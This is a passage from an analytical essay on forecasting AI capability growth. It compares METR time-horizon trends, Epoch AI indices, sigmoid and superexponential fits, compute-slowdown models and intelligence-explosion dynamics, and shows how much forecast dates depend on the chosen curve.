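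A jump of that size would make progress look faster even if the underlying rate had not changed. Scores rise 13.6 points in twelve months at the old slope, and the jump brings the gain to 19.4, so a simple before-and-after comparison would show progress at 1.4 times the old pace. Over two years, the same jump would give a ratio of only 1.2. To reach 1.9 in one year, scores would have to rise by about 26 points, so something besides the jump must have added six or seven.

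That "something" shows up mainly in the unreleased models. thezvi concedes that one could argue from the public models alone for a step at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate, but not with the internal models included. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, used Claude Opus 5.5 to redraw METR's chart with different trend lines. A jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one matched the points quite well. Starting the steeper slope ten weeks later gave 1.69. These are fits by eye, not a statistical comparison, but they suggest that a jump explains part of the 1.9 and a faster climb explains the rest.

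Growth rates also differ among Anthropic's models. dprkay found Mythos models rising by about 27 to 29 points a year and Opus models by nearly 35. These rates can't both last, since Opus would soon overtake Mythos. Opus models may be catching up, in which case extending their recent slope for several years would treat a temporary rate as permanent.

Public scores from Epoch AI suggest, as METR's estimate does, that growth has sped up, but this evidence is fragile because most of the speed-up comes from one model. The best Claude model's score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. It then rose by about 22 points a year, 1.7 times as fast, up to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. If the second period ends instead at Claude Opus 4.8, released 12 days before Fable 5, the rise is 16 points a year, or 1.3 times as fast as in the first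 period.

### Several companies, one frontier

Charts of AI progress usually follow the frontier, which is the best score by any company at each date. The frontier can speed up even if every company improves at a constant rate. Suppose one company's score rises by 10 points a year, while a second company starts 5 points behind and gains 20 points a year. The frontier rises at 10 points a year for six months, until the second company takes the lead, and at 20 points a year after that.

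A total can also grow at an increasing rate while each of its parts grows at a steady one. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that among the leading AI companies, OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. Their combined growth rose from 3.2-fold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised eightfold in early 2026, largely because Anthropic made up more and more of the total. Todd left open whether Anthropic could keep up its pace once it was most of the market.

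The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the breaks in capability growth in 2024 and 2025 are the same event at two companies. OpenAI's slope roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and the frontier's slope doubled too because OpenAI then led the field. Anthropic's scores show no break in 2024. Its slope roughly doubled in late 2025, and this is visible in ordinary ECI without any internal data. The frontier is not moving four times as fast as before 2024, as it would be if its slope had doubled twice.

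Epoch AI's scores support that last point. The frontier kept rising at about 15 points a year through the first half of 2026, while Anthropic sped up and then took the lead. METR's lower ratio for all developers, 1.4, is also consistent with it. At least in data on public models up to June, the evidence for a second acceleration is therefore weaker for AI as a whole than for Anthropic. If Anthropic was adopting a method that OpenAI already had, its speed-up would also be weak evidence about whether the rate will keep rising. METR instead attributes most of the current speed-up to AI helping with the research, which could be self-reinforcing.

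### Where the gains are

The three measures in which Epoch AI found acceleration rely heavily on programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in both fields, so companies can use reinforcement learning to train models on huge numbers of problems. Progress on work that is hard to check may not have sped up as much. The lack of acceleration on WeirdML is only weak evidence of this, because WeirdML is also a coding test that a computer can score.

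METR lists the same concern about its own estimate. AECI concentrates on tasks with verifiable answers, which could exaggerate the speed-up, and Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low, which would make any later rate look high. METR also warns of errors in the other direction. According to the translated summary on uncutnews.ch, it cautions that some growth rates had risen further very recently and that AECI had sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

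Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* criticizes benchmark trends by comparing them with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Naam finds that AI completes much shorter tasks in real research work than METR's chart would suggest. A constant gap between tests and real work would not affect a forecast of the growth rate, but Naam finds that the gap is widening. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly than the extrapolated METR trend.

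The record covers only four months at one company. Staff may also give AI harder tasks as it improves, which would hold down the success rate even if the models were improving quickly. Still, a forecast of AI's effect on real work depends on how quickly AI improves at that work, and a doubling time from tidy, automatically scored tasks may be the wrong measure.

### Steady on which scale?

All of these findings depend on how the scale turns test results into numbers. For the time horizon, the choice of scale is easy to see because the results can be plotted in either hours or doublings. An index like ECI also involves a choice of scale, but it is less visible.

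Epoch AI's mathematics index uses a standard formula for the chance that a model answers a question correctly:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a·(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI estimates all three from the answers and then charts θ, after a simple rescaling. Now define a new ability, h = e^θ, and a new difficulty, t = e^b. The same formula becomes

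p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^a)

This is METR's formula for the time horizon, with a in place of β. The two versions make identical predictions for every model and question, so no test result could favour one over the other. Yet if θ rises in a straight line, h rises exponentially. METR's version has the advantage that its t is a length of time, which people can measure. But equal ratios of human time are not equal steps in difficulty for AI, as Nguyen and Fithian showed for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes.

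More generally, let I be an index and let y = f(I) be any other scale that puts the models in the same order. The slope on the new scale is

dy/dt = f′(I) × dI/dt

If an index I rises at a constant rate, a rescaled index f(I) rises at the rate f′(I) · dI/dt, which changes as I climbs unless f is a straight line. Steady progress on one scale can therefore speed up or slow down on another. Adding a constant or changing the size of the unit keeps steady growth steady, so Epoch AI's arbitrary values of 130 and 150 have no effect on a slope ratio.

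The two main measures already disagree in this way. Epoch AI estimated that growth sped up by 90% in ECI and by 40% in the time horizon after each measure's breakpoint. If both estimates are right, each doubling of the time horizon came with about 36% more ECI points after the breaks than before. The difference could also be due to noise or the different dates. dprkay suggests that indices like ECI may tend to produce straight lines because people design new benchmarks in response to what the latest models can do. If so, ECI's steady rise since 2024 would be weak evidence that the underlying progress was steady.

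If the growth rate suddenly doubles on one smooth scale, it doubles on all of them, because f′(I) has the same value just before and just after the break and so cancels out of the slope ratio. A change of scale can straighten out a gradual bend, though. METR's 1.9 is a ratio of averages over many months on each side of October 2025, so the choice of scale could account for some of it.

Comparing how long two companies took to cover the same stretch of an index also works on any scale, because it uses only the order of the scores. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI took 259 days to go from 150.0, with GPT-5, to 161.7, with GPT-5.5 Pro. Anthropic took 197 days to go from just under 150.0, with Claude Opus 4.5, to 162.5, with Claude Fable 5. It gained slightly more in about three quarters of the time. The two companies' scores at each end differ by less than their margins of error, and a company that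 follows another may have an easier path, so the comparison shows only that Anthropic was probably faster over that stretch, not that either company's own rate had changed.

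## Models in which the growth rate changes

Models of AI progress include four influences that could change the growth rate. Growth could slow if developers can no longer expand their computing power as fast, or if current methods run out of room for improvement. It could speed up if long tasks become easier to master once AI can do medium-length ones, or if AI takes over more of the work of AI research. A constant-rate forecast would overestimate progress if growth slows and underestimate it if growth speeds up, and several of these influences could act at once.

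### Growth tied to computing power

Developers have expanded their computing power roughly exponentially for years and may not be able to go on doing so. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimate what a slowdown would do to the time horizon. Their model has two equations. The first is

Y = F(A·C)

where Y is the time horizon, C is the computing power used to train a model, and A is a multiplier for better algorithms. If A doubles, a developer can train an equally good model with half the computing power. F can be any smooth function. The second equation describes how algorithms improve:

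dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the computing power spent on experiments, and λ and β are positive numbers. (This β is unrelated to the one in METR's curve.) More experiments speed up progress, but each further percentage gain in A takes more of them, because the easy ideas are found first.

The link between computing power and the time horizon follows in three steps.

1. By the first equation, the growth rate of Y is s × (growth rate of A + growth rate of C), where s is the percentage rise in the horizon from 1% more training computing power.
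2. Dividing the second equation by A makes the growth rate of A proportional to E^λ / A^β. If A grows quickly, the denominator catches up and growth slows. If A grows slowly, the opposite happens. Growth in A therefore settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E, and at recent rates it gets halfway there within months.
3. If a company splits its computing power between training and experiments in fixed proportions, both grow as fast as the total. The growth rate of Y is then s × (1 + λ/β) times the growth rate of total computing power.

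Whitfill, Snodin and Becker argue that s is constant, because both the horizon and computing power grew steadily from 2019 to 2025. If so, the two growth rates stay proportional, and a forecaster needs to know only their past ratio, not s, λ or β.

Testing whether s is constant requires models that differ in computing power but not in algorithms. Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 each come in several sizes trained in nearly the same way. The Llama models were measured on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR usually does, and the other horizons were inferred from benchmark scores. On logarithmic scales, the horizon rose with computing power in roughly straight lines over about four orders of magnitude. With a separate starting level for each family and benchmark, a single slope of about 0.45 explained 91% of the remaining variation. At that slope, ten times the computing power multiplies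 the horizon by about 2.8.

The largest models fell somewhat below the lines. Meta trained every size of Llama 3 on the same text, which may have left the largest models short of data. Correcting for this raised the figure to 95%, but some of the bend remained. This is a fairly weak test because it covers only two families of models.

The forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its spending on computing power up to 2030. Growth stays close to its historical rate until about 2028 and then slows. The forecast assumes that growth continues at the 2029–2030 rate afterwards and that computing power gets cheaper as quickly as before. The slowdown delays the projected date for month-long tasks at 50% success from 2029 to 2033. At 80% success, the delay is seven years.

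The delay is longer at 80% because that horizon is shorter, so more of its doublings fall after the slowdown. If the growth rate drops from g₁ to g₂ doublings a year with n doublings still to go, the delay in years is

n × (1/g₂ − 1/g₁)

When growth falls from 2 doublings a year to 1, a milestone two doublings away arrives one year late, and one eight doublings away arrives four years late. The delays are longer if the bend in the Llama and Qwen data is real. In a version of the model with diminishing returns to computing power, the milestone of week-long tasks arrives seven years late instead of two.

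A constant-rate forecast overestimates future capability if growth in computing power slows, and underestimates it if that growth speeds up. A shorter estimation window can't correct for a slowdown that hasn't happened yet, but companies' spending plans give some warning of it.

The model's most debatable assumption is that only computing power drives algorithmic progress. Adding human researchers to the model changes little. OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6-fold a year, and with staff included, halving the growth of computing power cuts the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. AI systems that do research could matter much more. The model omits them and so rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own software faster and faster without extra hardware. Whitfill and colleagues accept that their forecast would fail once such a process began.

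The argument that s is constant also assumes that the time horizon grew steadily, but METR's rebuilt test later showed faster growth since 2023. Unless growth in computing power sped up by as much, the long-run ratio of horizon growth to compute growth is too low for today's models, and the forecast dates are too late.

### Growth that levels off

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data support a plateau about as well as they support continued exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve, also called a sigmoid, to the horizons of 15 record-setting models, the latest from November 2025:

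h = K / (1 + e^(−δ·(t − t₀)))

K is the ceiling, δ sets the steepness, and t₀ is the inflection point, after which the curve gets flatter. The best fit put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, which had already passed.

On a logistic curve the growth rate falls from the start, and by the inflection point it is half its initial value. An exponential fitted to the early part of the curve and extended to s years after the inflection point gives

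forecast / truth = 1 + 2^(g·s)

where g is the early growth rate in doublings a year. If g is 2, the forecast is 25% too high a year before the inflection point. It is five times too high a year after it and 17 times too high a year after that. A constant-rate forecast of a quantity that levels off is always too high, and by more every year, although the error is hard to notice before the inflection point.

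A sigmoid's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point. The fit puts that point in mid-2025, when horizons were around two hours, so it implies a ceiling of roughly four hours. Later models soon passed it. Claude Opus 4.5, which was released in November 2025 but is missing from the data set, had a horizon of more than five hours on METR's rebuilt test. Even the low end of METR's wide interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was above four hours.

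Ge and colleagues also propose a model with two parts, in which reasoning ability multiplies the ability of the underlying base model:

h = γ₁ × b(t) × (1 + γ₂ × r(t))

Here b is base ability and r is reasoning ability, which counts only for models trained to reason. Each follows its own sigmoid, with fitted inflection points in November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, the trend looked steady because the two curves overlapped, with reasoning ability starting to rise quickly as base ability levelled off.

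They prove that if several sigmoids have evenly spaced inflection points, their product grows exponentially until the first one levels off, then more slowly each time another does, and stops growing after the last. Between the first and last inflection points, the logarithm of the product is roughly a downward-bending parabola, so the growth rate falls by about the same amount each year. When the growth rate falls steadily like this, a forecast date can be wrong by any amount. Growth stays exponential only if a new component takes off whenever an old one levels off, so extending METR's line assumes that breakthroughs will keep coming.

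The argument for the sigmoids is based on how closely each curve matches the points used to fit it. The last column below is the root mean squared error.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss, in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27 | 5 |
| Two-part model, sigmoids | 204 | 14 |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 |
| Two-part model, splines (flexible curves built from polynomials) | 512 | 23 |
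| Two-part model, exponentials | 2,875 | 54 |

The right shape can't be determined from these numbers. METR's exponential is a special case of the two-part exponential model, with the reasoning term reduced to zero, so the two-part version should fit at least as well. Its typical error is three times as large because the models were fitted to different criteria. METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon, while the two-part models were fitted by maximising the likelihood of the test results. Only the single sigmoid was fitted by minimising errors in minutes, the measure used in the table. Errors in minutes also depend almost entirely on the newest AI models, because errors on a horizon as short as GPT-2's two seconds are tiny when measured in minutes.

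The two-part sigmoid model also needs six parameters to describe the trend, against two for METR's line, and is fitted to only 15 AI models. Ge and colleagues acknowledge the extra parameters and the unequal comparison. They present the plateau as a plausible alternative rather than a rigorous forecast.

The two-part model stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. METR's tasks can no longer test this, but its study of Anthropic found faster progress up to October and no plateau. Ge and colleagues could explain this by a new breakthrough as large as reasoning. Their model can't predict when such a breakthrough will come, so it helps little in dating a plateau.

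### Doublings that get easier

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, gave substantial weight to a rising growth rate. Their forecast, which accompanied the scenario *AI 2027*, estimates when a company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task its best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. They started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland gave a 45% chance that the doubling time would stay constant, a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, and a 10% chance that each would take 10% more. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%.

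If the first doubling takes t₁ and each later one takes d times as long as the one before, n doublings take

t₁ × (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d)

If the first doubling takes t₁ and each later one takes d times as long as the one before, with d below 1, then infinitely many doublings take only t₁ / (1 − d) in total. With t₁ = 4.5 months and d = 0.9, that is 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite on a definite date, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity or blow-up. Lifland and Jurkovic disagreed about the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Lifland's central estimate was ten years and Jurkovic's was six weeks. The shape of the curve changes how much this disagreement matters.

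| Horizon needed | Doublings from 15 minutes | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks of work | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years of work | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| Infinite | no limit | never | 45 months |

If doublings get easier in this way, a constant-rate forecast puts ten-year tasks three years too late. The higher threshold adds more than two years at a constant doubling time, but only about eight months when doublings shorten. These times leave out the model's other adjustments, including a separate speed-up from AI's help with research, which makes doublings take less calendar time even in the constant-doubling case.

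Lifland and Jurkovic gave two main reasons for expecting doubling times to shorten. For people, the step from one-month to two-month tasks seems smaller than the step from one-day to two-day tasks, and horizons had already been growing faster since 2024.

titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, found neither reason convincing. titotal, a computational physicist, pointed out that AI has far more examples to learn from for short tasks than for long ones. An amateur can get through a week's job by following tutorials, but a year's job takes experience. The recent speed-up could be a one-time boost or a lasting move to a faster exponential, and many other upward-bending curves would fit it too. The 10% figure also mattered a great deal to the result, yet the original simulations never varied it.

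titotal also noticed that the blow-up date, t₁ / (1 − d), doesn't depend on the starting horizon. With the same doubling time, an AI that could manage only a nanosecond of work would reach a horizon of a trillion years almost as soon as one that started at 15 minutes. A Reddit user tried a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds in the simulation, and the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026, with a median of 2035.

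The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argues that the doubling time should depend on how capable AI is, not on the date. An AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would be much earlier on the same curve and would improve much more slowly. Under the 10% rule, if the doubling that starts at 15 minutes takes 4.5 months, the roughly 36 doublings from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes would have taken about 160 years.

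This answers the nanosecond example well, but it doesn't show that doublings get easier. The AI Futures Project offers two arguments that they do. One is METR's point that the trend must become superexponential before an AI can match human experts at everything. The argument is sound if humans are nowhere near the limit of coding ability and horizons are measured relative to human time. But it doesn't show when the trend becomes superexponential, and growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before that point.

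The other argument is that doubling the length of a task requires different skills at different lengths. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialised knowledge, whereas going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes better planning, better division of work into parts, and better detection of mistakes. A long project uses these skills repeatedly, so improving them should help with many long tasks at once. This is plausible, but nobody has measured it for AI.

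Lifland tried to quantify his intuitions before checking what they implied for d. Comparing the step from one to four hours with the step from one to four weeks gave a d of about 0.93. Comparing one to four weeks with one to four years gave about 0.7. On these estimates, a single d of 0.9 bends the curve too much at short horizons and too little at long ones. The project found no better curve that was similarly simple and chose 0.92 for its next model.

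The project accepted several of titotal's corrections. One fixed a bug that overstated how much AI would speed up research on the way to a superhuman coder, which made the median date nine months later. All the corrections together, including those from another critic, moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut his probability for a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The project still concluded that it should have given superexponential growth more than 45%.

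In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced the earlier model, slower growth in computing power and staff bends the trend down, while easier doublings and AI's help with research bend it up. Each doubling needs less additional effective compute than the last, whereas the earlier model tied easier doublings directly to calendar time. Effective compute is training computing power multiplied by software efficiency, much like A·C in the equation that links the time horizon to computing power. The horizon therefore becomes infinite at a certain amount of effective compute, and this happens later if the growth of computing power slows.

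The choice of curve still matters a lot. With Kokotajlo's parameters, replacing the superexponential trend with a plain exponential delays the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff, by five years, to 2034. A plain exponential with the faster doubling time of recent models, about four months, gives 2030, so updating the constant rate removes most of the difference.

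Kokotajlo thought the rapid expansion of reinforcement learning was a more likely cause of the recent speed-up than an approaching blow-up, because other benchmarks had sped up too, including ones that should not grow superexponentially. He expected growth to fall back towards its long-run average, since companies could not sustain that expansion once reinforcement learning made up most of their training. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), however, his median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months.

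Most of the difference between the old and new models had other causes. With Lifland's median parameters and superexponential growth, the old model gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder, and the new one gives December 2031. About two of those five years come from a smaller estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can automate coding. The old model ignored diminishing returns, so a twofold boost to research permanently doubled the pace of software progress. The rest comes in roughly equal parts from changed parameters, slower growth in computing power and staff, and accounting for the computing power that experiments need.

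### AI that does AI research

If better AI speeds up research, as METR thinks is happening at Anthropic, and faster research produces better AI, the growth rate feeds on itself. Economists usually describe this loop with the equation

dA/dt = k × A^r

where A is the AI's ability or efficiency. If r is 1, A grows exponentially. If r is less than 1, growth is slower than exponential, and if r is more than 1, A becomes infinite at a finite date.

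The exponent follows from the equation for algorithmic progress, dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ, with AI researchers in place of experiments. On a fixed amount of hardware, more efficient software lets a company run more copies of its AI, so AI labour is proportional to A. Substituting A for E gives an exponent of 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 if λ is larger than β, meaning that extra research effort brings gains faster than the remaining ideas get harder to find.

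Nobody knows which side of this threshold AI research is on. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* uses a measure of the returns to software research, and progress accelerates when that measure is above 1. The paper estimates a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and gives about a 60% chance that software progress would speed up further after an initial boost from automation.

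Estimates for OpenAI that Whitfill and colleagues use in a side calculation point to a milder loop. Labour has a weight of 0.67 in research, with computing power making up the rest, and λ/β is 0.95. Suppose AI did all the research labour, on computing power that grows at a steady rate g. The growth rate of A, written a, would then settle where

a = 0.95 × (g + 0.67·a)

which gives a ≈ 2.6g, compared with 0.95g in their main model. The horizon's growth rate is proportional to g + a, so it would be about 1.9 times as high as before. The horizon would move to a faster exponential and stay there. At a weight of 0.67, a runaway loop would need a λ/β of at least 1.5. Both estimates are rough and come from a single company.

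Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives a more basic reason to doubt blow-ups. The equation above treats feedback as continuous, but AI improves in steps, because a company has to build a model before that model can help build the next one. Ord calls the time each step takes the generation time. If it can't fall below some minimum, only a limited number of steps fit into any finite period. Each step adds a finite amount, so A stays finite at every date, however large the gains per step become.

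A blow-up therefore needs generation times that shrink quickly enough for infinitely many of them to add up to a finite time. Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI keeping up the steady doubling of computer speeds. If the first doubling takes two years and each one doubles the speed of the AI researchers, the next takes one year, then six months, and so on, so all the doublings fit into four years. The arithmetic is the same as in the *AI 2027* curve, except that each step is half as long as the last instead of 10% shorter.

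Ord thinks generation times are unlikely to get close to zero. Developing new chip-making technology takes decades, and improving the main training run takes months. An AI can rewrite the software tools around itself in seconds, but those gains would soon run out if the model itself didn't improve. Shrinking doubling times are not enough to make a measure reach infinity in a finite time, because the doubling time also falls when each generation brings larger gains. If a measure grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, it would grow faster than exponentially but never reach infinity.

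A growth curve that reaches infinity at a finite date also does not always imply something impossible. Ord notes that an infinite time horizon would mean only that an AI does the kinds of task in METR's test with perfect reliability, which is possible without unlimited intelligence. On a chart of success rates, the same event would appear as a line reaching 100%.

If generation times have a floor and each trip around the loop multiplies A by a fixed factor, Ord expects growth to go through four phases:

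1. **Human-speed exponential.** People do the research, and A doubles at a steady rate.
2. **Superexponential growth.** AI takes over more of the work, generation times fall and the growth rate climbs.
3. **Faster exponential.** Generation times reach their floor, and A doubles at a new, higher steady rate.
4. **Plateau.** A approaches some limit, of the hardware, the training data or the methods, and the curve turns out to have been an S-curve.

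The bias of a constant-rate forecast depends on the phase. A growth rate estimated in the first phase is too low throughout the second and third. The constant rate is correct again once the whole estimation window lies in the third phase, but it becomes too high at the plateau.

A forecaster who corrects for the rising rate can also be wrong. Suppose the growth rate climbs by 2 doublings a year each year, reaches 8, and then stops rising. At that point, one forecaster fits a straight line to the past two years, gets 6 doublings a year, and forecasts 12 doublings over the next two years. Another knows the current rate is 8, assumes it will keep rising as before, and forecasts 20. The true number is 16, so the first forecast is 4 doublings too low and the second is 4 too high.

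Ord's model is theoretical, isn't fitted to data, and gives no dates for the phases. Ord also concedes that nobody has settled what A should measure. In the model, the growth rate stops climbing when generation times stop falling, so Ord suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report their generation times.

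## How much the forecast depends on the chosen curve

In a sensitivity analysis, a forecaster changes the assumptions behind a forecast and records how much the result changes. The simplest kind, a one-way analysis, changes one assumption at a time and holds the rest fixed. A joint analysis changes several at once, which matters when the effect of one assumption depends on another. Forecasts of AI time horizons need both, because the effect of nearly every other assumption depends on the shape of the growth curve.

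### Changing one assumption at a time

Kwa and colleagues forecast when AI would be able to do month-long tasks, then tested how one source of error at a time affected that date. The sources included the choice of tasks, the choice of AI models and noise in the human times, and the test perturbed the data 10,000 times. They also calculated by hand that the date would be 4.8 years later if the doubling time were twice as long, but only 0.6 years later if o1's horizon were half as long. Every version kept the exponential curve, so they didn't test how a different curve would change the date.

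METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) examines an earlier step, the conversion of test results into a horizon. The choice of tasks matters most, and can move a horizon by a factor of two either way. Dropping the publicly available tasks, for example, cut the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to just over 7. Other reasonable formulas for how success falls with task length cut recent 50% horizons by up to 35%. Under METR's own formula, better results on short tasks can lower the horizon. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes into successes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. This happens because the formula gives very short tasks a near-certain chance of success, so a few failures there flatten the whole curve, which then crosses 50% at a longer task length.

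Cutting an estimate from 12 hours to 7 removes about three quarters of a doubling, or some three months of progress at the recent pace. The effect on a forecast is larger, because most of these choices change the estimates for the newest AIs much more than those for older ones, and lowering only the last few points reduces the slope of the trend as well as its level.

Assumptions about the curve can move a forecast date by decades. METR (2026) pointed out that changing one parameter in the AI Futures Model, which sets how much easier each doubling gets, can put the arrival of the Automated Coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050. That model has 33 parameters, while METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses 8, partly to avoid this kind of sensitivity. A smaller model is easier to check, but fixing a parameter without evidence for its value hides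 the uncertainty about it.

### Four curves for the same data

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, kept the data fixed and varied the curve. The data came from METR's rebuilt test and included AIs up to GPT-5.2, from December 2025. Moss used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of exam questions together. The formula is the one behind Epoch AI's mathematics index, in which the chance of success rises with the AI's ability θ and falls with the task's difficulty b. Moss then tied both difficulty and ability to time:

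b = α + κ·ln(task length) + the task's own deviation

θ = f(release date) + the AI's own deviation

Longer tasks are harder on average, but tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty. Moss estimated that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long. If the growth curve f is a straight line, the horizon grows exponentially, and Moss's estimate of the doubling time is 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1), close to METR's.

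The method is Bayesian. It starts from a prior, a spread of plausible values for each unknown, and uses the data to update it into a posterior. The brackets in the table show the range that contains 95% of the posterior for each date, at 50% success.

| Curve for ability | Parameters | Month-long tasks | 125-year tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
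| Quadratic | 3 | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Power law | 3 | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Saturating | 4 | almost never | almost never |

Moss took the 125-year target from the AI Futures Model, where it is the horizon an Automated Coder would need. The saturating curve levels off before reaching even a month.

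All four curves fitted about equally well. Their scores for predicting left-out results differed by at most about 6 points, and the average squared error of the predicted success rates was the same to three decimal places. This is a weak test, because an AI's other results already give a good estimate of its ability, so the trend adds little to the prediction for one more task. Epoch AI ran a stricter test, in which each curve had to forecast later AIs, but several upward-bending curves remained plausible there too.

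The fit of the saturating curve is a reason not to dismiss a plateau, and Ge and colleagues made a similar case. But the conference version of their paper is titled *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, a stronger claim than such fits can support. Progress since December 2025 has also made a plateau look less likely.

Each interval assumes that its own curve is correct. The linear curve's interval for 125-year tasks starts in June 2031, a year and a half after the quadratic curve's central date. Someone who reported only the linear row would seem fairly sure of a date, even though an equally good fit gives an earlier one. Moss also warned that all the intervals are too narrow, because the model treats the human times as exact.

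### Why the curves agree on the past

A gradual change in the growth rate is hard to detect in a short record. If the growth rate rises by 1 doubling a year each year, a straight line fitted to two years of data stays within a third of a doubling, or about 26%, of the true curve over those two years. That is well within METR's error bars for a single AI, which have usually been a factor of two each way. Two years after the data end, the line is too low by 4.3 doublings, a factor of 20. After four years it is too low by 12.3 doublings, a factor of about 5,000.

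Moss also tried a curve with a finite-time singularity. The posterior for the date of the singularity hardly moved from the prior, so the date that came out was the one Moss had put in. A simple curve of this type shows why:

h = A / (t₁ − t)^q

Here the horizon h becomes infinite at t₁, and it grows at 1.44·q/(t₁ − t) doublings a year. A curve that becomes infinite soon and has a small q can therefore have the same growth rate today as one that becomes infinite later and has a large q. For example, two curves could have the same horizon now and both be growing at 2 doublings a year, but one becomes infinite in 5 years (q = 6.9) and the other in 10 (q = 13.9). Two years ago, their horizons would have differed by only about a fifth.

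An earlier claim of an upcoming singularity resulted from a fitting mistake. *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR capabilities estimates*, a LessWrong post, reported that a hyperbola fitted METR's data better than an exponential. The user gjm found that the post had fitted the hyperbola to the horizons but the exponential to their logarithms, and had measured both errors on the horizons. When both curves were fitted the same way, the exponential did better, and the post's author accepted the correction.

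### The dispute over 80% success

Moss also argued that METR's horizons at 80% success were too long by roughly a factor of ten. The argument depends on whether 80% success at a given length means an 80% chance on a typical task, one of average difficulty for its length, or an 80% average over all tasks of that length. Moss called the horizon under the second meaning the marginal horizon. The two horizons agree at 50% success but not at 80%, where hard tasks lower the average more than easy tasks raise it. For example, an AI with a 90% chance on a typical task might have a 98.5% chance on an easier task and a 55% chance on one that is harder by the same amount on the model's difficulty scale. Those two chances average 77%.

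The marginal horizon is more useful for someone about to give an AI a random task. Moss said METR computed the typical horizon and so ignored the hard tasks.

Thomas Kwa, the first author of METR's paper, disagreed in the comments. METR fits its curve to every attempt at tasks of a given length, hard and easy, so the variation in difficulty already flattens the curve. Kwa put METR's 80% horizon at 42 minutes for the newest AI in the comparison, which he thought was Claude Opus 4.5. Moss's model gave about 110 minutes for the typical horizon and 5 for the marginal one.

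Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, agreed that the marginal horizon was the right target, but his own Bayesian model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent AIs. He suspected that Moss's horizons were so short because many task lengths are researchers' guesses rather than measured times. He had heard that, for some tasks with both a guess and a measured time, only about 60% of the guesses were within a factor of three of the measured time. Moss's model treats these errors as real differences in difficulty, which widens the estimated spread of difficulty and lowers the marginal horizon.

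Moss conceded that METR had not computed the typical horizon, but still argued that METR's figure was not the marginal one either, because METR never explicitly averages over the spread of difficulty. Moss also conceded that any estimate at 80% would depend mostly on the prior, because there is so little data on human times.

This exchange weakened the claim of a tenfold error. METR's later checks also moved the 80% horizon in the opposite direction, with other formulas raising it by up to 100% and a correction for noise in the task lengths raising it by perhaps 20%. The 80% horizon remains very uncertain. Moss's marginal figure is about four doublings below twice METR's figure, or a year and a half of progress at Moss's doubling time. The dispute does not affect the dates at 50% success.

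### Which assumptions move the date most

The table uses Moss's dates to compare the assumptions. It shows how many months each change moves the forecast date for 125-year tasks, starting from 50% success. The last row is calculated from the pace of each curve.

| Change | From the linear curve | From the quadratic curve |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to the other curve | 31 earlier | 31 later |
| Aim for month-long tasks | 46 earlier | 25 earlier |
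| Require 80% on a random task (Moss's disputed estimate) | 25 later | 12 later |
| Require 80% on a typical task | 5 later | 2 later |
| Halve every horizon | 4 later | about 2 later |

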